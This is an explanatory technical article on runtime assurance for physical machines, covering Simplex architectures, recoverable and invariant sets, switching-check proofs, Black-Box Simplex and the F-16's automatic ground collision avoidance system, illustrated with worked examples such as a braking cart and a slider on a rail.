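# Verified fallback controllers: how Simplex architectures and backup policies secure indefinite safety with short-horizon checks

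## How a verified fallback replaces a long forecast with a short check

A verified fallback controller is a simple program that can take over a machine from a more capable controller. The more capable one, called the primary controller, normally flies the aircraft, steers the car or regulates the voltage in a small power grid. It may be a neural network, a large conventional program or a human, and usually nobody can prove that it will never do something dangerous. The fallback only does something simple, such as braking or levelling the wings and climbing, so engineers can prove which situations it can recover from. A third component, the switching check, runs many times a second and lets the primary controller act only if the fallback could still rescue the machine afterwards.

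Engineers have invented this arrangement repeatedly, under many names. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the field, lists sandboxing, active safety, safety filtering and emergency braking among them, with uses in road vehicles, walking robots, spacecraft and air traffic control. Testing alone cannot replace it where the stakes are high. Commercial aviation sets its threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure at about one in a billion flight hours, which is more hours than any test programme flies.

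Proving a machine safe by predicting its motion, rather than by testing it, gets harder as the forecast gets longer, because the forecast must allow for everything the model leaves out, and that allowance grows with time. Suppose that slopes, wind and worn parts can together add as much as 0.5 m/s² of acceleration that the model lacks. A constant acceleration $w$ shifts a vehicle by $\tfrac12 wt^2$ in $t$ seconds, so the predicted position can be wrong by 6.25 m after 5 seconds, 900 m after a minute and 3,240 km after an hour. With an error that large, a worst-case forecast of an hour's drive can't rule out a collision.

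A controller that corrects its own errors keeps the real spread far smaller than that. But a forecast can account for those corrections only with a trustworthy description of the controller, and nobody has one for the primary controller. The calculation adds further error. Verification programs enclose the states a machine might reach in simple shapes, such as boxes or ellipsoids, that are slightly too large at each step, and the excess accumulates. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, notes that for nonlinear machines this error compounds quickly enough to make verification fail on safe systems. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe the same effect in forecasts that run on board, where it triggers the fallback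 too early.

A fallback controller makes the long forecast unnecessary. If the machine is always in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, nobody needs to predict where it will be in an hour.

### The sets

The example throughout is a cart rolling towards a wall at 20 m/s. Its brakes decelerate it at 4 m/s², its motor can accelerate it at up to 2 m/s², and a computer runs the switching check every 0.1 s (the control period).

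The *state* of a machine is the list of numbers that, together with the commands and disturbances still to come, fixes its motion. For the cart these are the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$. The *safe set* contains all states that violate no safety requirement at that instant; for the cart, all states with $d \ge 0$. (Terms vary here. Hobbs and colleagues call this the constraint set, and reserve "safe set" for something narrower.)

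A machine in the safe set may be unable to stay there. A cart 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s has hit nothing yet, but it needs $v^2/(2\cdot 4) = 50$ m to stop. To be secure, the machine must also be in the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback controller keeps it in the safe set from then on. If the cart's fallback is full braking, its recoverable set is every state with $d \ge v^2/8$. This set depends on both the fallback and the machine. A gentler fallback that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 100 m to stop from the same speed, so its recoverable set is smaller.

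An *invariant set* is one that the machine never leaves once inside, under a given controller. The cart's recoverable set is invariant under braking because the spare distance, $h = d - v^2/8$, stays constant. While the cart brakes, $d$ and $v^2/8$ both fall at the rate $v$, so their difference does not change. A cart that starts to brake with 3 m to spare stops 3 m from the wall.

The last component is the *terminal set*, a small invariant set in which every fallback manoeuvre must end. For the cart, this set is "at rest, short of the wall". For fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, Hobbs and colleagues give safe holding circles as the equivalent. The *fallback horizon* is the time the fallback needs to reach the terminal set, and for the cart at 20 m/s it is 5 s.

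In symbols, let $S$ be the safe set and let $\varphi(t; x, w)$ be the state $t$ seconds after the fallback takes over in state $x$, under a disturbance $w$ that stays within its assumed bounds. Then the recoverable set is

$$R = \{x : \varphi(t; x, w) \in S \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{ and all permitted } w\}.$$

A set $I$ is invariant under the fallback if $x \in I$ implies $\varphi(t;x,w) \in I$ for all $t \ge 0$ and all permitted $w$. The terminal set $T$ is such a set, with $T \subseteq S$. For a fallback horizon $H$, define also

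$$R_H = \{x : \varphi(t;x,w) \in S \text{ for } 0 \le t \le H, \text{ and } \varphi(H;x,w) \in T, \text{ for all permitted } w\}.$$

Every state in $R_H$ belongs to $R$, because the machine is safe up to time $H$ and the invariance of $T$ keeps it safe after that. $R$ is defined over infinite time, but a computer can test whether a state is in $R_H$ by simulating $H$ seconds. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that $R_H$ always contains $T$ and that some controller can keep the machine inside $R_H$ forever. When $H = 0$, $R_H$ is no larger than $T$, and a longer horizon enlarges it. Bastani makes the same point about a robot whose only fallback is to stay at rest, noting that it is perfectly safe but never moves.

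### The theorem

Let $\Delta$ be the control period, and let $u$ be the command the primary controller proposes in state $x$. Write $\mathrm{Reach}_{\le\Delta}(x,u)$ for the set of states the machine might pass through during the period, and $\mathrm{Reach}_{=\Delta}(x,u)$ for the set of states it might be in at the end. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) state the switching rule in terms of these sets, and the result is as follows.

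*Theorem.* Let the machine start in $R$. At the start of each period, let the primary controller act only if $\mathrm{Reach}_{\le\Delta}(x,u) \subseteq S$ and $\mathrm{Reach}_{=\Delta}(x,u) \subseteq R$. Otherwise let the fallback act for that period. Then the machine is in $S$ at all times.

*Proof.* Let $x_k$ be the state at the start of period $k$. We claim that $x_k \in R$ for every $k$, and that the machine stays in $S$ throughout every period. The starting state $x_0$ is in $R$ by assumption. Now suppose that $x_k$ is in $R$.

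If the check passes, its two conditions give the result directly: the machine stays in $S$ during the period and ends it in $R$.

If the check fails, the fallback takes over at $x_k$, which is in $R$. By the definition of $R$, the machine would stay in $S$ for as long as the fallback kept control, so it stays in $S$ for this period. Any disturbance that could occur after $x_{k+1}$ could also have occurred later in the run from $x_k$, so the fallback would keep the machine in $S$ from $x_{k+1}$ onwards. Therefore $x_{k+1}$ is also in $R$.

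Either way $x_{k+1} \in R$, and the claim follows for all $k$ by induction. Every instant lies in some period, so the machine is never outside $S$. ∎

The condition on the path matters because checking only the end point could miss a collision along the way. A drone's predicted path could cross a power line in the middle of a period and end in a recoverable position on the other side.

As an example of the theorem, suppose the cart's primary controller has failed and constantly commands full acceleration. One period of full acceleration at speed $v$ uses up $0.15v + 0.015$ metres of spare distance, because the cart moves closer to the wall and its stopping distance grows. At 20 m/s that is 3.015 m, so the check passes only if the cart is at least about 53.0 m from the wall, which is its 50 m stopping distance plus the 3.015 m. Suppose it starts 54 m away. The check passes once, and the cart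 accelerates to 20.2 m/s, leaving 0.985 m of spare distance. The check then fails for 35 periods while the fallback brakes. At 6.2 m/s, another period of acceleration would use less than the remaining spare distance, so the check passes and the cart speeds up for a tenth of a second. The fallback then brakes it to a halt 4 cm from the wall. After two more brief accelerations, the cart stops permanently at 1 cm.

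Real systems add a buffer rather than run a machine that close. But the primary controller in this example was as bad as it could be, and the safety proof still held because it assumed nothing about that controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof therefore gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they replace that controller with a new version.

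The induction still holds if engineers do not know $R$ exactly and test against a smaller set inside it, because every state in the smaller set is also in $R$, and the fallback works from anywhere in $R$. Damare and colleagues similarly note that a condition that triggers the fallback more often than necessary is still safe. But if the set includes even a few states from which the fallback fails, the guarantee no longer holds.

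The check looks only one period ahead, but its conclusion covers all time because the fallback has been proved, once, to be safe for ever from every recoverable state, that is, every state in $R$. For the cart, a line of algebra was enough. For a harder machine, engineers may look for a *barrier certificate*, a function of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and that the fallback never lets go from nonnegative to negative. The cart's spare distance $h$ is such a function. Alternatively, a program may compute the states that the fallback can reach, step by step, until it arrives at a fixpoint, where a new batch lies wholly inside the states already covered and no further states can appear. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) observe that accumulating error can prevent a program from ever finding a fixpoint, and that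 the original papers on the approach, and many recent ones, simply assume a verified fallback and a correct switch. They rightly call these assumptions very strong, since the theorem does not hold without them. The approach is still worthwhile because the proof concerns a program that only brakes.

### Two ways to run the check

Engineers can find the recoverable set $R$ before the machine runs. The controller then needs to look only one period ahead, and the check is a comparison of numbers. The cart's computer needs only the formula $d \ge v^2/8$ and a margin for how much $d$ and $v$ can change in one period. Early designs stored $R$ as an ellipsoid in the state space, which makes the check a single line of arithmetic.

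To calculate the allowance, Damare and colleagues estimate the barrier certificate's value at the end of the period with a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates from its present value and rates of change. They then subtract a proved upper bound on whatever the expansion omits. For the cart at full acceleration, the first term predicts a loss of 3.0 m and the bound on the rest is 0.015 m, which gives the 3.015 m found above. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, use a simpler margin, the worst rate of change at the present state multiplied by the length of the period. For the cart, this gives 3.0 m, which is 1.5 cm too little because the cart keeps gaining speed during the period. A small buffer would cover the gap, but the example shows that the allowance must account for every state the cart could reach during the period.

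A check can also use the primary controller's actual command instead of the worst possible one. If that command only holds the cart's speed, the cart passes the check from 52.0 m.

Precomputed sets are quick to use. On a small wheeled robot, Jäger and colleagues measured an average decision time of 0.028 ms and a maximum of 4.13 ms, less than a tenth of the control period. But finding the sets takes a lot of computation, and may be infeasible for machines with many state variables. Bastani points out that a robot that must handle any arrangement of obstacles has to include the obstacles in its state, and each added variable multiplies the computation.

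The other form of the check finds out on the spot whether the fallback would work, by simulating it. At each control period the computer does the following:

1. It predicts the state at the end of the period if the primary controller's command goes through.
2. From that state it simulates the fallback manoeuvre, step by step.
3. It accepts the command if the whole simulated path stays in the safe set and ends in the terminal set. Otherwise the fallback acts.

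This check tests membership of $R_H$, so the lookahead is one period plus the fallback horizon. After accelerating for one 0.1 s period, the cart would be moving at 20.2 m/s and would need another 5.05 s to stop, giving a lookahead of 5.15 s. The distance needed is still about 53.0 m because the manoeuvre is the same. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both forms of the check on a vehicle facing a wall, with ten checks a second, and found nearly identical behaviour.

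The computation needed for each check depends on the number of simulated steps, not on the length of the mission. A cart that drives for a year runs the same five-second simulation at every check. Kim and colleagues tested Bastani's version in a simulated corridor with a moving obstacle. With a fallback horizon of 12 s, each check took 1.31 ms on average, against an update interval of 100 ms. If a check runs out of time, Bastani's rule treats the state being checked as unrecoverable, and the fallback takes over. This is safe because the previous check already established that the fallback works from the present state.

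Simulation even removes the need to trust the fallback in general. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which a black-box program, possibly a neural network, proposes a new escape manoeuvre at every step, and a simple monitor checks it. When a proposal fails the check, the machine carries out the last one that passed. The induction still works, but the fact that carries over from one period to the next is now "the computer holds a checked escape path from here" instead of "the state is in $R$".

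This form of the check has its own weaknesses. A simulation computes separate points along a path, and a cart at 20 m/s moves 2 m between points 0.1 s apart, so a careless check could miss a narrow obstacle between them. Hobbs and colleagues concede that such a test does not strictly prove invariance, but they consider it adequate for most purposes and mention finer steps or a tightened safe set as remedies. They also warn that a longer simulated manoeuvre is more sensitive to noise. This is the same growth in uncertainty that affects long forecasts, but over seconds.

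Many systems combine the two forms. The larger the terminal set computed in advance, the shorter the simulation needed to reach it. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, proved that one such combination keeps the machine safe. On an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright, the region in which the primary controller could operate was 227% larger than with the earlier method.

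### Five assumptions

The theorem is proven, but its premises may not hold. The cart has the least margin just after the last command the check allows, when it is travelling at 20.2 m/s with 51.0 m left and needs all of that distance to stop.

1. *The bound on model error is true.* If the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of the promised 4, the cart hits the wall at about 10 m/s. A designer who expects such errors can build them in. With the unmodelled 0.5 m/s² from the opening example, the cart may accelerate at 2.5 and brake at only 3.5, and the check passes from about 60.6 m instead of 53.0. Those 7.6 m are the whole price of the uncertainty, and the price is the same for a trip of one minute or one hour. The bound has to hold, though, and it comes from measurement and judgement, not from the proof.

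2. *The computer knows the state closely enough.* A speedometer that reads 20 m/s when the truth is 21 hides 5 m of stopping distance. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 1 m/s, they can run the check for the worst speed consistent with the reading, and it then passes from 58.3 m. Bastani's theorem assumes accurate perception of obstacles outright.

3. *The switch and the fallback work, and in time.* Half a second's delay before the brakes bite sends the cart into the wall at 9 m/s. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states the limit plainly: the original Simplex design protects against faults in the primary controller only, and its guarantee lapses if the fallback or the decision module does not execute correctly. A crash of the computer that runs all three is outside the theorem.

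4. *The surroundings keep to their assumed limits.* The wall stands still. A truck in its place, rolling towards the cart at 5 m/s, would cover another 25 m while the cart braked. Where other machines or people are involved, the proof needs a premise about their conduct. Mehmood and colleagues prove a whole group of robots free of collisions on condition that every member runs the same scheme, each pair sharing equally the duty to stay apart. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a rule for automated driving, runs the induction with assumed limits on how other drivers brake and accelerate.

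5. *The terminal set stays safe.* The proof treats "at rest, short of the wall" as safe for ever, which is reasonable for a wall and wrong for a cart that has stopped on a level crossing. Some resting places are also precarious in themselves. A balanced rod is at rest when exactly upright, and the slightest push topples it, so Bastani adds a stabilising controller and calculates how far from upright it still works. Even a safe holding circle lasts only as long as the fuel. Hobbs and colleagues avoid that problem in a spacecraft example by choosing as the terminal set orbits around the target that the craft follows with its engines off.

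## The Simplex architecture: a simple controller guarding a complex one

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture, probably the best-known arrangement of this kind, in the first half of the 1990s. They wanted a way to install new control software in a plant that had to keep running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality with a minor software change. The technician who wrote the original code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had shut the process down at a cost of thousands of dollars, so the line manager refused to try again.

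Critical plants often guard against computer failure by running the same program on several computers and following the majority, but this does not help with software upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new program has a bug, the plant follows the faulty program. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox, and they avoided it by dropping the requirement that redundant programs agree. An old controller can back up a new one that behaves quite differently, provided that the old one meets the safety requirements, just as an airliner's oxygen masks can keep passengers alive without doing everything its pressurised cabin does.

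The Simplex demonstration used an inverted pendulum controlled by a personal computer. Audience members were invited to rewrite the control program while it was running and insert any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. Real upgrades also had a trial period, in which the new program received live sensor data and the system monitored its output without using it. The new program took over only when its output had settled.

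Sha named the principle in a 2001 article, "Using simplicity to control complexity". His favourite example from practice is the Boeing 777. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, he describes it as having two flight controllers. The normal one was new, complex and tuned for a wide range of conditions. The secondary one used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The 777 under its normal controller should therefore stay within the states that the secondary controller can stabilise. The reason to trust the secondary controller is its service record, which is good evidence but not a proof. In 2000, Danbing Seto, Enrique Ferreira and Theodore Marz published a case study on designing the fallback for the F-16's automatic landing by mathematical optimisation, a method explained below.

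### Why an unchecked command can be safe to execute

Simplex has the three components introduced earlier: a primary controller, a fallback controller and a decision module, which runs the switching check. It differs from older fault-tolerant software in what the decision module examines.

In the older approach, engineers check the answer. Suppose they have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they can. They let the fast program rearrange a list but prevent it from adding, deleting or altering entries. Then they check that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. Sha points out that this combination always sorts correctly, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

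It is rarely possible to test whether a control command is correct. When a flight computer commands two degrees of elevator, for example, there may be no way to determine whether two degrees is right. Sha observed that this test is unnecessary if the state that follows the command is recoverable, because the fallback can then correct any error. The decision module can therefore give the command "the benefit of doubt".

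The same reasoning covers components that nobody could verify. After surgery, a patient may press a button to get morphine from a pump, and the pump has to be safe however the patient uses the button. In some aircraft, the autopilot meets the strictest certification level for software, while the more complex flight guidance program that directs it meets only a lower one.

A safety check does not catch a primary controller that keeps the system in recoverable states but does nothing useful, such as one that drives a robot in small circles. Sha and colleagues addressed this in a version with three computers, where two monitored the third, the leader, and could vote it out for violating safety requirements or performance requirements such as response time. They proved that the vote would remove a faulty leader within two sampling periods of its fault becoming detectable, using the slowest computer's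 sampling period.

### Computing the recoverable set

In the previous section, we derived the cart's recoverable set from the stopping-distance formula. Simplex designers usually derive such a set from a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the fallback is in control.

Take a slider on a rail, $x$ metres from the centre and moving at $v$ metres per second. A motor sets its acceleration $u$, so $\dot x = v$ and $\dot v = u$. The slider must stay within 1 m of the centre, and the motor can supply at most 2 m/s² in either direction. The fallback is $u = -x - 2v$, which acts like a spring pulling the slider to the centre and a damper slowing it down. A suitable Lyapunov function is

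$$V = 1.5x^2 + xv + 0.5v^2.$$

Under the fallback, its rate of change is

$$\dot V = (3x+v)\,v + (x+v)(-x-2v) = -x^2 - v^2,$$

which is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre. The states with $V \le c$ form an ellipse, and since $V$ never rises, a slider that starts inside the ellipse never leaves it. Every such ellipse is invariant. What remains is to find the largest one that respects both limits.

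The motor's limit is also a limit on the state, because the fallback's command depends only on $x$ and $v$: it requires $|x + 2v| \le 2$. To find how large such a combination can get inside the ellipse, write $V = s^\top P s$ with

$$s = \begin{pmatrix} x\\ v\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad P^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest value of $a^\top s$ over the ellipse $V \le c$ is $\sqrt{c\,a^\top P^{-1}a}$. For the position, $a = (1,0)$ and the maximum is $\sqrt c$, so the rail allows any $c$ up to 1. For the motor, $a = (1,2)$ and the maximum is $3\sqrt c$, which must not exceed 2. The motor's limit is tighter, so the largest admissible level is $c = 4/9$, or about 0.444.

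The switching check is now one line of arithmetic. It passes if the primary controller's command would leave the slider at rest half a metre from the centre, at $(0.5, 0)$, where $V = 0.375$. It fails if the slider would be at the same place but moving outwards at 0.2 m/s, because $V$ would then be $0.495$.

That second state is in fact harmless. From $(0.5, 0.2)$, the fallback would let the slider drift out to only 0.53 m and would require at most 0.9 m/s² from the motor. The slider is simple enough that we can compute its true recoverable set exactly, and the ellipse covers only about half of it.

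Part of that loss comes from an arbitrary choice of $P$. Seto and Sha showed in 1999 how to choose it well, and Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, restate their test. If each limit has the form $a_i^\top s \le 1$, the ellipse $s^\top P s \le 1$ respects all of them exactly when $a_i^\top P^{-1}a_i \le 1$ for every $i$. Let $Q = P^{-1}$, and let $A$ be the matrix that describes the machine under the fallback, so that $\dot s = As$. The requirements on $Q$ are then

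$$AQ + QA^\top \prec 0, \qquad a_i^\top Q a_i \le 1 \ \text{ for all } i,$$

where $\prec 0$ means that the matrix is negative definite, which makes $V$ fall. Both conditions are linear in $Q$. They are called *linear matrix inequalities*, and standard programs can efficiently find the positive definite $Q$ that satisfies them with the largest ellipse. For the slider the best choice gives $1.25x^2 + xv + v^2 \le 1$. This ellipse has 59% more area than the first one and covers nearly four-fifths of the true recoverable set. It also admits the state $(0.5, 0.2)$, where the new function is 0.45.

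The optimisation also works for larger machines if their equations and limits are linear. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that there is no direct way to produce a trusted fallback and decision module for nonlinear machines.

### Moving the proof to run time

Later designs move some of the analysis from design time to run time, on the machine's own computer. The real-time reachability design that Stanley Bak and colleagues published in 2014 keeps the precomputed ellipsoid but adds a check when the next state would fall outside it. The decision module calculates where the fallback could take the machine from that state, and accepts the command if every possible path enters the ellipsoid without breaking a limit on the way. For the slider at $(0.5, 0.2)$, with the original ellipse, simulating 0.18 seconds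 of motion is enough to decide.

Bak's design still needs a fallback that engineers have verified in advance, but Black-Box Simplex, described by Mehmood and colleagues in 2021, does not. As in the systems described earlier, an unverified program proposes escape manoeuvres and the machine falls back on the last one that passed its check. At each step the primary controller proposes a single command, and the fallback, which may be a neural network or an optimiser with bugs, adds a plan for getting to safety afterwards. If the decision module finds the whole sequence permanently safe, it replaces the stored sequence with the new one. Either way, it then executes the first command of the stored sequence.

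The safety proof applies the previous section's induction to the stored plan. The same proof covers a module that rejects every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem, called transparency. Suppose the primary controller always leaves a way to stay safe, the fallback finds one whenever one exists, and the module accepts every permanently safe plan. Under this theorem, the module then applies the primary controller's command at every step. No real fallback fully meets the second condition, but the theorem implies that any unnecessary intervention comes from a failure of at least one of the three.

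Mehmood and colleagues first tested the design in a simulation of robots crossing a circle to reach the opposite side. Both controllers were optimisers that the researchers sometimes stopped early, so that they produced unsafe plans. With twelve robots, the module rejected the proposed commands ten times and used a stored plan instead. All twelve arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

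The second test used a detailed simulation of F-16s. The fallback consisted of neural networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks give turning advice for one pair of aircraft at a time. The primary controller flew every aircraft straight across a circle, towards a collision in the middle. The table gives the closest distance between any two aircraft. The usual threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 ft, but Mehmood and colleagues set the module to require a separation of 1,500 ft.

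| Aircraft | Neural networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

Both systems were safe in the four-aircraft case, so the smaller distance is the better result. Black-Box Simplex changed the aircraft's straight paths only as much as the 1,500 ft rule required, while the networks alone sent them on wide detours. In the fifteen-aircraft case, the aircraft circled as if on a roundabout, though nobody had programmed them to do so.

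These results hold for the simulated aircraft, but a real group would need faster checks and an allowance for errors in following the plan. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Simulating a one-minute manoeuvre by fifteen aircraft, one after another, would therefore take about 16 seconds, while the system chose new commands every two seconds. Late checks do not endanger anyone, but they leave the aircraft flying old plans. The slider's fallback corrects its own errors, whereas a fixed list of commands lets them grow. If a robot's speed is uncertain by 0.1 units per second, a 3.6-second plan adds 0.36 units of uncertainty to its position. Mehmood and colleagues calculated these growing regions for seven robots in about two milliseconds, so the decision module can allow for them, but the robots must then keep wider gaps.

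The decision module still has to be correct, and the robots' version has a gap. It classifies a plan as permanently safe if the robots' final straight-line paths do not cross. But one robot could pass behind a slow neighbour without crossing its path and come within half a unit of it, well below the 1.7-unit minimum. This was unlikely in these tests because the fallback drove the robots outwards from the circle, but the published condition does not rule it out.

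Jäger and colleagues divided the work differently. Their wheeled robot must stay within 1 m of a planned path, and how far it can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends. Before the robot runs, a program divides the possible position and heading errors into small cells and the possible bends into bands. For each band, it computes the cells from which the fallback can return to the path in time. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. While driving, the robot estimates the bends ahead, looks up the relevant bands, and treats a state as recoverable only if the fallback can recover from its cell in all of them. On a gentle bend, the primary controller therefore has more room than a single worst-case set would allow. The robot also has two fallbacks, a slow one that can recover from more states and a fast one that returns to the path sooner,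 and it can begin a recovery with the slow one and finish with the fast one.

In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, checking one period (0.05 s) ahead was enough. Jäger and colleagues ran 4,000 trials in which they reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path. On the real robot, the same check failed, and injected faults took the robot 5 to 11 m off the path. The equations omit wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, so the computed set included states from which the real robot could not recover in time. Checking 15 periods ahead kept every deviation below 0.69 m, while 10 periods was not always enough. With 12 periods, a neural network trained on human driving steered the robot around an urban test track. The fallback took over about once per run, for about a second, and the largest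 deviation was 0.41 m. The longer lookahead was chosen by experiment, so the guarantee for the real robot depends on those trials as much as on the proof.

### Handing control back

Under the theorem, the primary controller can resume as soon as its next command passes the check. Black-Box Simplex works this way, as did the cart that alternately braked and accelerated on its way to the wall. On a real machine, rapid switching makes the ride jerky and wears out the motors.

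A common remedy is to make the condition for returning control to the primary controller stricter than the condition for letting it keep control. Jäger and colleagues return control only when the Lyapunov function has fallen below a set fraction of its limit. With a fraction of 0.8, the slider's primary controller would keep control up to $V = 0.444$ but, after losing it, would regain it only once $V$ fell to 0.356. At $(0.5, 0)$, where $V$ is 0.375, the fallback would therefore stay in control briefly. In simulations of the wheeled robot, fractions between 0.8 and 1 made no systematic difference, probably because the robot's recoverable set extends well beyond the ellipsoid where the handover takes place.

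Switching back to a controller that is still faulty is safe, because the check will intervene again, but it may achieve nothing. The switching procedure in *RSimplex* has no step for returning control. That seems a sensible default when the fault may be physical damage or an intruder, since neither is likely to go away by itself.

### Keeping the trusted part trustworthy

All of this assumes that the fallback and the decision module keep working when the primary controller fails. According to Sha, faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part, which must run on time and must work correctly under every fault the designers have allowed for.

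The 1995 design gave each subsystem its own area of memory, so a stray write in one could not damage another. All communication with the plant passed through the safety unit, which could shut the primary controller out. A program stuck in a loop could still keep the fallback from getting processor time. To prevent this, Sha and colleagues proposed either counting the processor cycles each program used or giving the safety unit higher priority, so it always ran first.

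All of these components still shared one operating system, which could crash or fall to an attacker. *System-Level Simplex*, a later design from Sha's group, moves the fallback and the decision module to a separate chip. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) built on that design after the discovery of Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers. Stuxnet drove motors at 1,410 Hz and then at 2 Hz, outside their normal range of 807 to 1,210 Hz, while showing the operators normal readings. In S3A, the primary controller runs on an ordinary computer. A trusted chip reads the sensors, runs the fallback and decides which controller's command reaches the motor, so an attacker with full control of the computer still has to get each command past the chip.

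The chip also checks for intruders by timing the primary controller. Control programs are repetitive, so their run times vary little. After warming up, Mohan and colleagues' pendulum controller took between 13,070 and 14,660 processor cycles for most runs, a range of about 0.6 microseconds. If a run is too long or too short, or if the computer's idle periods are abnormal, the chip switches to the fallback before the pendulum has begun to tilt.

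The timing band could be this narrow only because Mohan and colleagues disabled interrupts while the controller ran and switched off the neighbouring processor core. A busier computer would need a wider band, which would give an intruder more time to run code undetected. Their simulated attack added a loop of arithmetic, the kind of change a timing check can detect. An attacker who altered only a stored number, such as the strength of a correction, might not change the timing, which would leave only the ordinary check of the pendulum's state to catch the attack.

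That check in turn depends on the sensors. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, Crenshaw (2008) studied model cars that sometimes collided and traced flaws to the camera system that located them. She rebuilt that system using the Simplex approach. It then reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time and gave a confidence level for each position, so a car could stop when its location was uncertain.

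Separate hardware does not protect against physical damage, which can invalidate the proof even when every program is intact. Suppose one support of the slider's rail gives way and the rail tilts by 7 degrees, so that gravity adds an acceleration of 1.2 m/s² that the model lacks. The fallback $u = -x - 2v$ would bring the slider to rest 1.2 m from the centre, where its spring term $-x$ balances gravity. Starting from rest at the centre, the slider would pass the 1 m limit after about three seconds, although the motor is strong enough to hold it.

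RSimplex, by Wang and colleagues, adds a monitor for such changes. It estimates unmodelled forces by smoothing the difference between the machine's actual motion and the motion the model predicts for the commands sent. Because the prediction accounts for those commands, erratic commands from the primary controller do not trigger the monitor. The decision module switches to the fallback when the estimate exceeds a threshold or when the state is about to leave the recoverable set. The fallback then subtracts the estimated force from its command.

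On the tilted rail, that correction would bring the slider back to the centre, but it would use 1.2 of the motor's 2 m/s². The remaining 0.8 is enough for an ellipse of level 0.071 instead of 0.444, which has 16% of the original area. Wang and colleagues also shrink their recoverable set in advance, because the estimate is never perfect. They prove a bound on how far the damaged machine can depart from its ideal path, and they keep the switching boundary at least that far inside the ellipsoid. To make up for some of this reduction, they combine the sets of several fallbacks and use whichever fallback's set contains the current state.

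In 5,000 simulated runs of an aircraft's pitch motion, with damage injected at different moments, the monitor detected the damage within 0.2 seconds 99.9% of the time. It missed one very rapid vibration because the smoothing removed the signal. In that case, the fallback takes over only when the aircraft nears the edge of the recoverable set, and the aircraft takes much longer to settle.

The proof holds only if engineers know in advance how severe the damage can be. It also assumes that sensors and actuators never fail, so it does not cover a jammed elevator or a dead motor.

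## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the best-documented fallback of this kind in regular service. It takes control when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot. The pilot is the primary controller, whose behavior nobody can verify. In a hard turn, for example, blood can drain from the pilot's brain and cause a blackout, leaving nobody flying the aircraft even though it is working perfectly.

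Accident investigators call this type of crash *controlled flight into terrain*. It can also happen to pilots who are disoriented, distracted or concentrating too hard on a target. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) attributes 75% of F-16 deaths and 26% of aircraft losses to it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives the same figure for deaths but attributes roughly half of aircraft losses to it.

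Engineers had a working version of Auto GCAS by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of accident data. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that analysis in 2003 and found that it counted accidents but left out the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. When he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. Mapes estimated that every dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft, and the Air Force approved it.

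### The check and the recovery

The aircraft carries a digital map of terrain heights and finds its position by GPS. Its computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately, and compares that path with the ground ahead. According to Thuloweit, in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the recovery starts as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at a nominal 5 G, with the wings producing lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. The pilot regains control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

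The system uses the simulated form of the switching check. The safe set is everything above the ground, and the recovery manoeuvre ends in a climb. The climb does not guarantee safety indefinitely, because the aircraft may descend again if the pilot is still unconscious, but the same check would then start another recovery.

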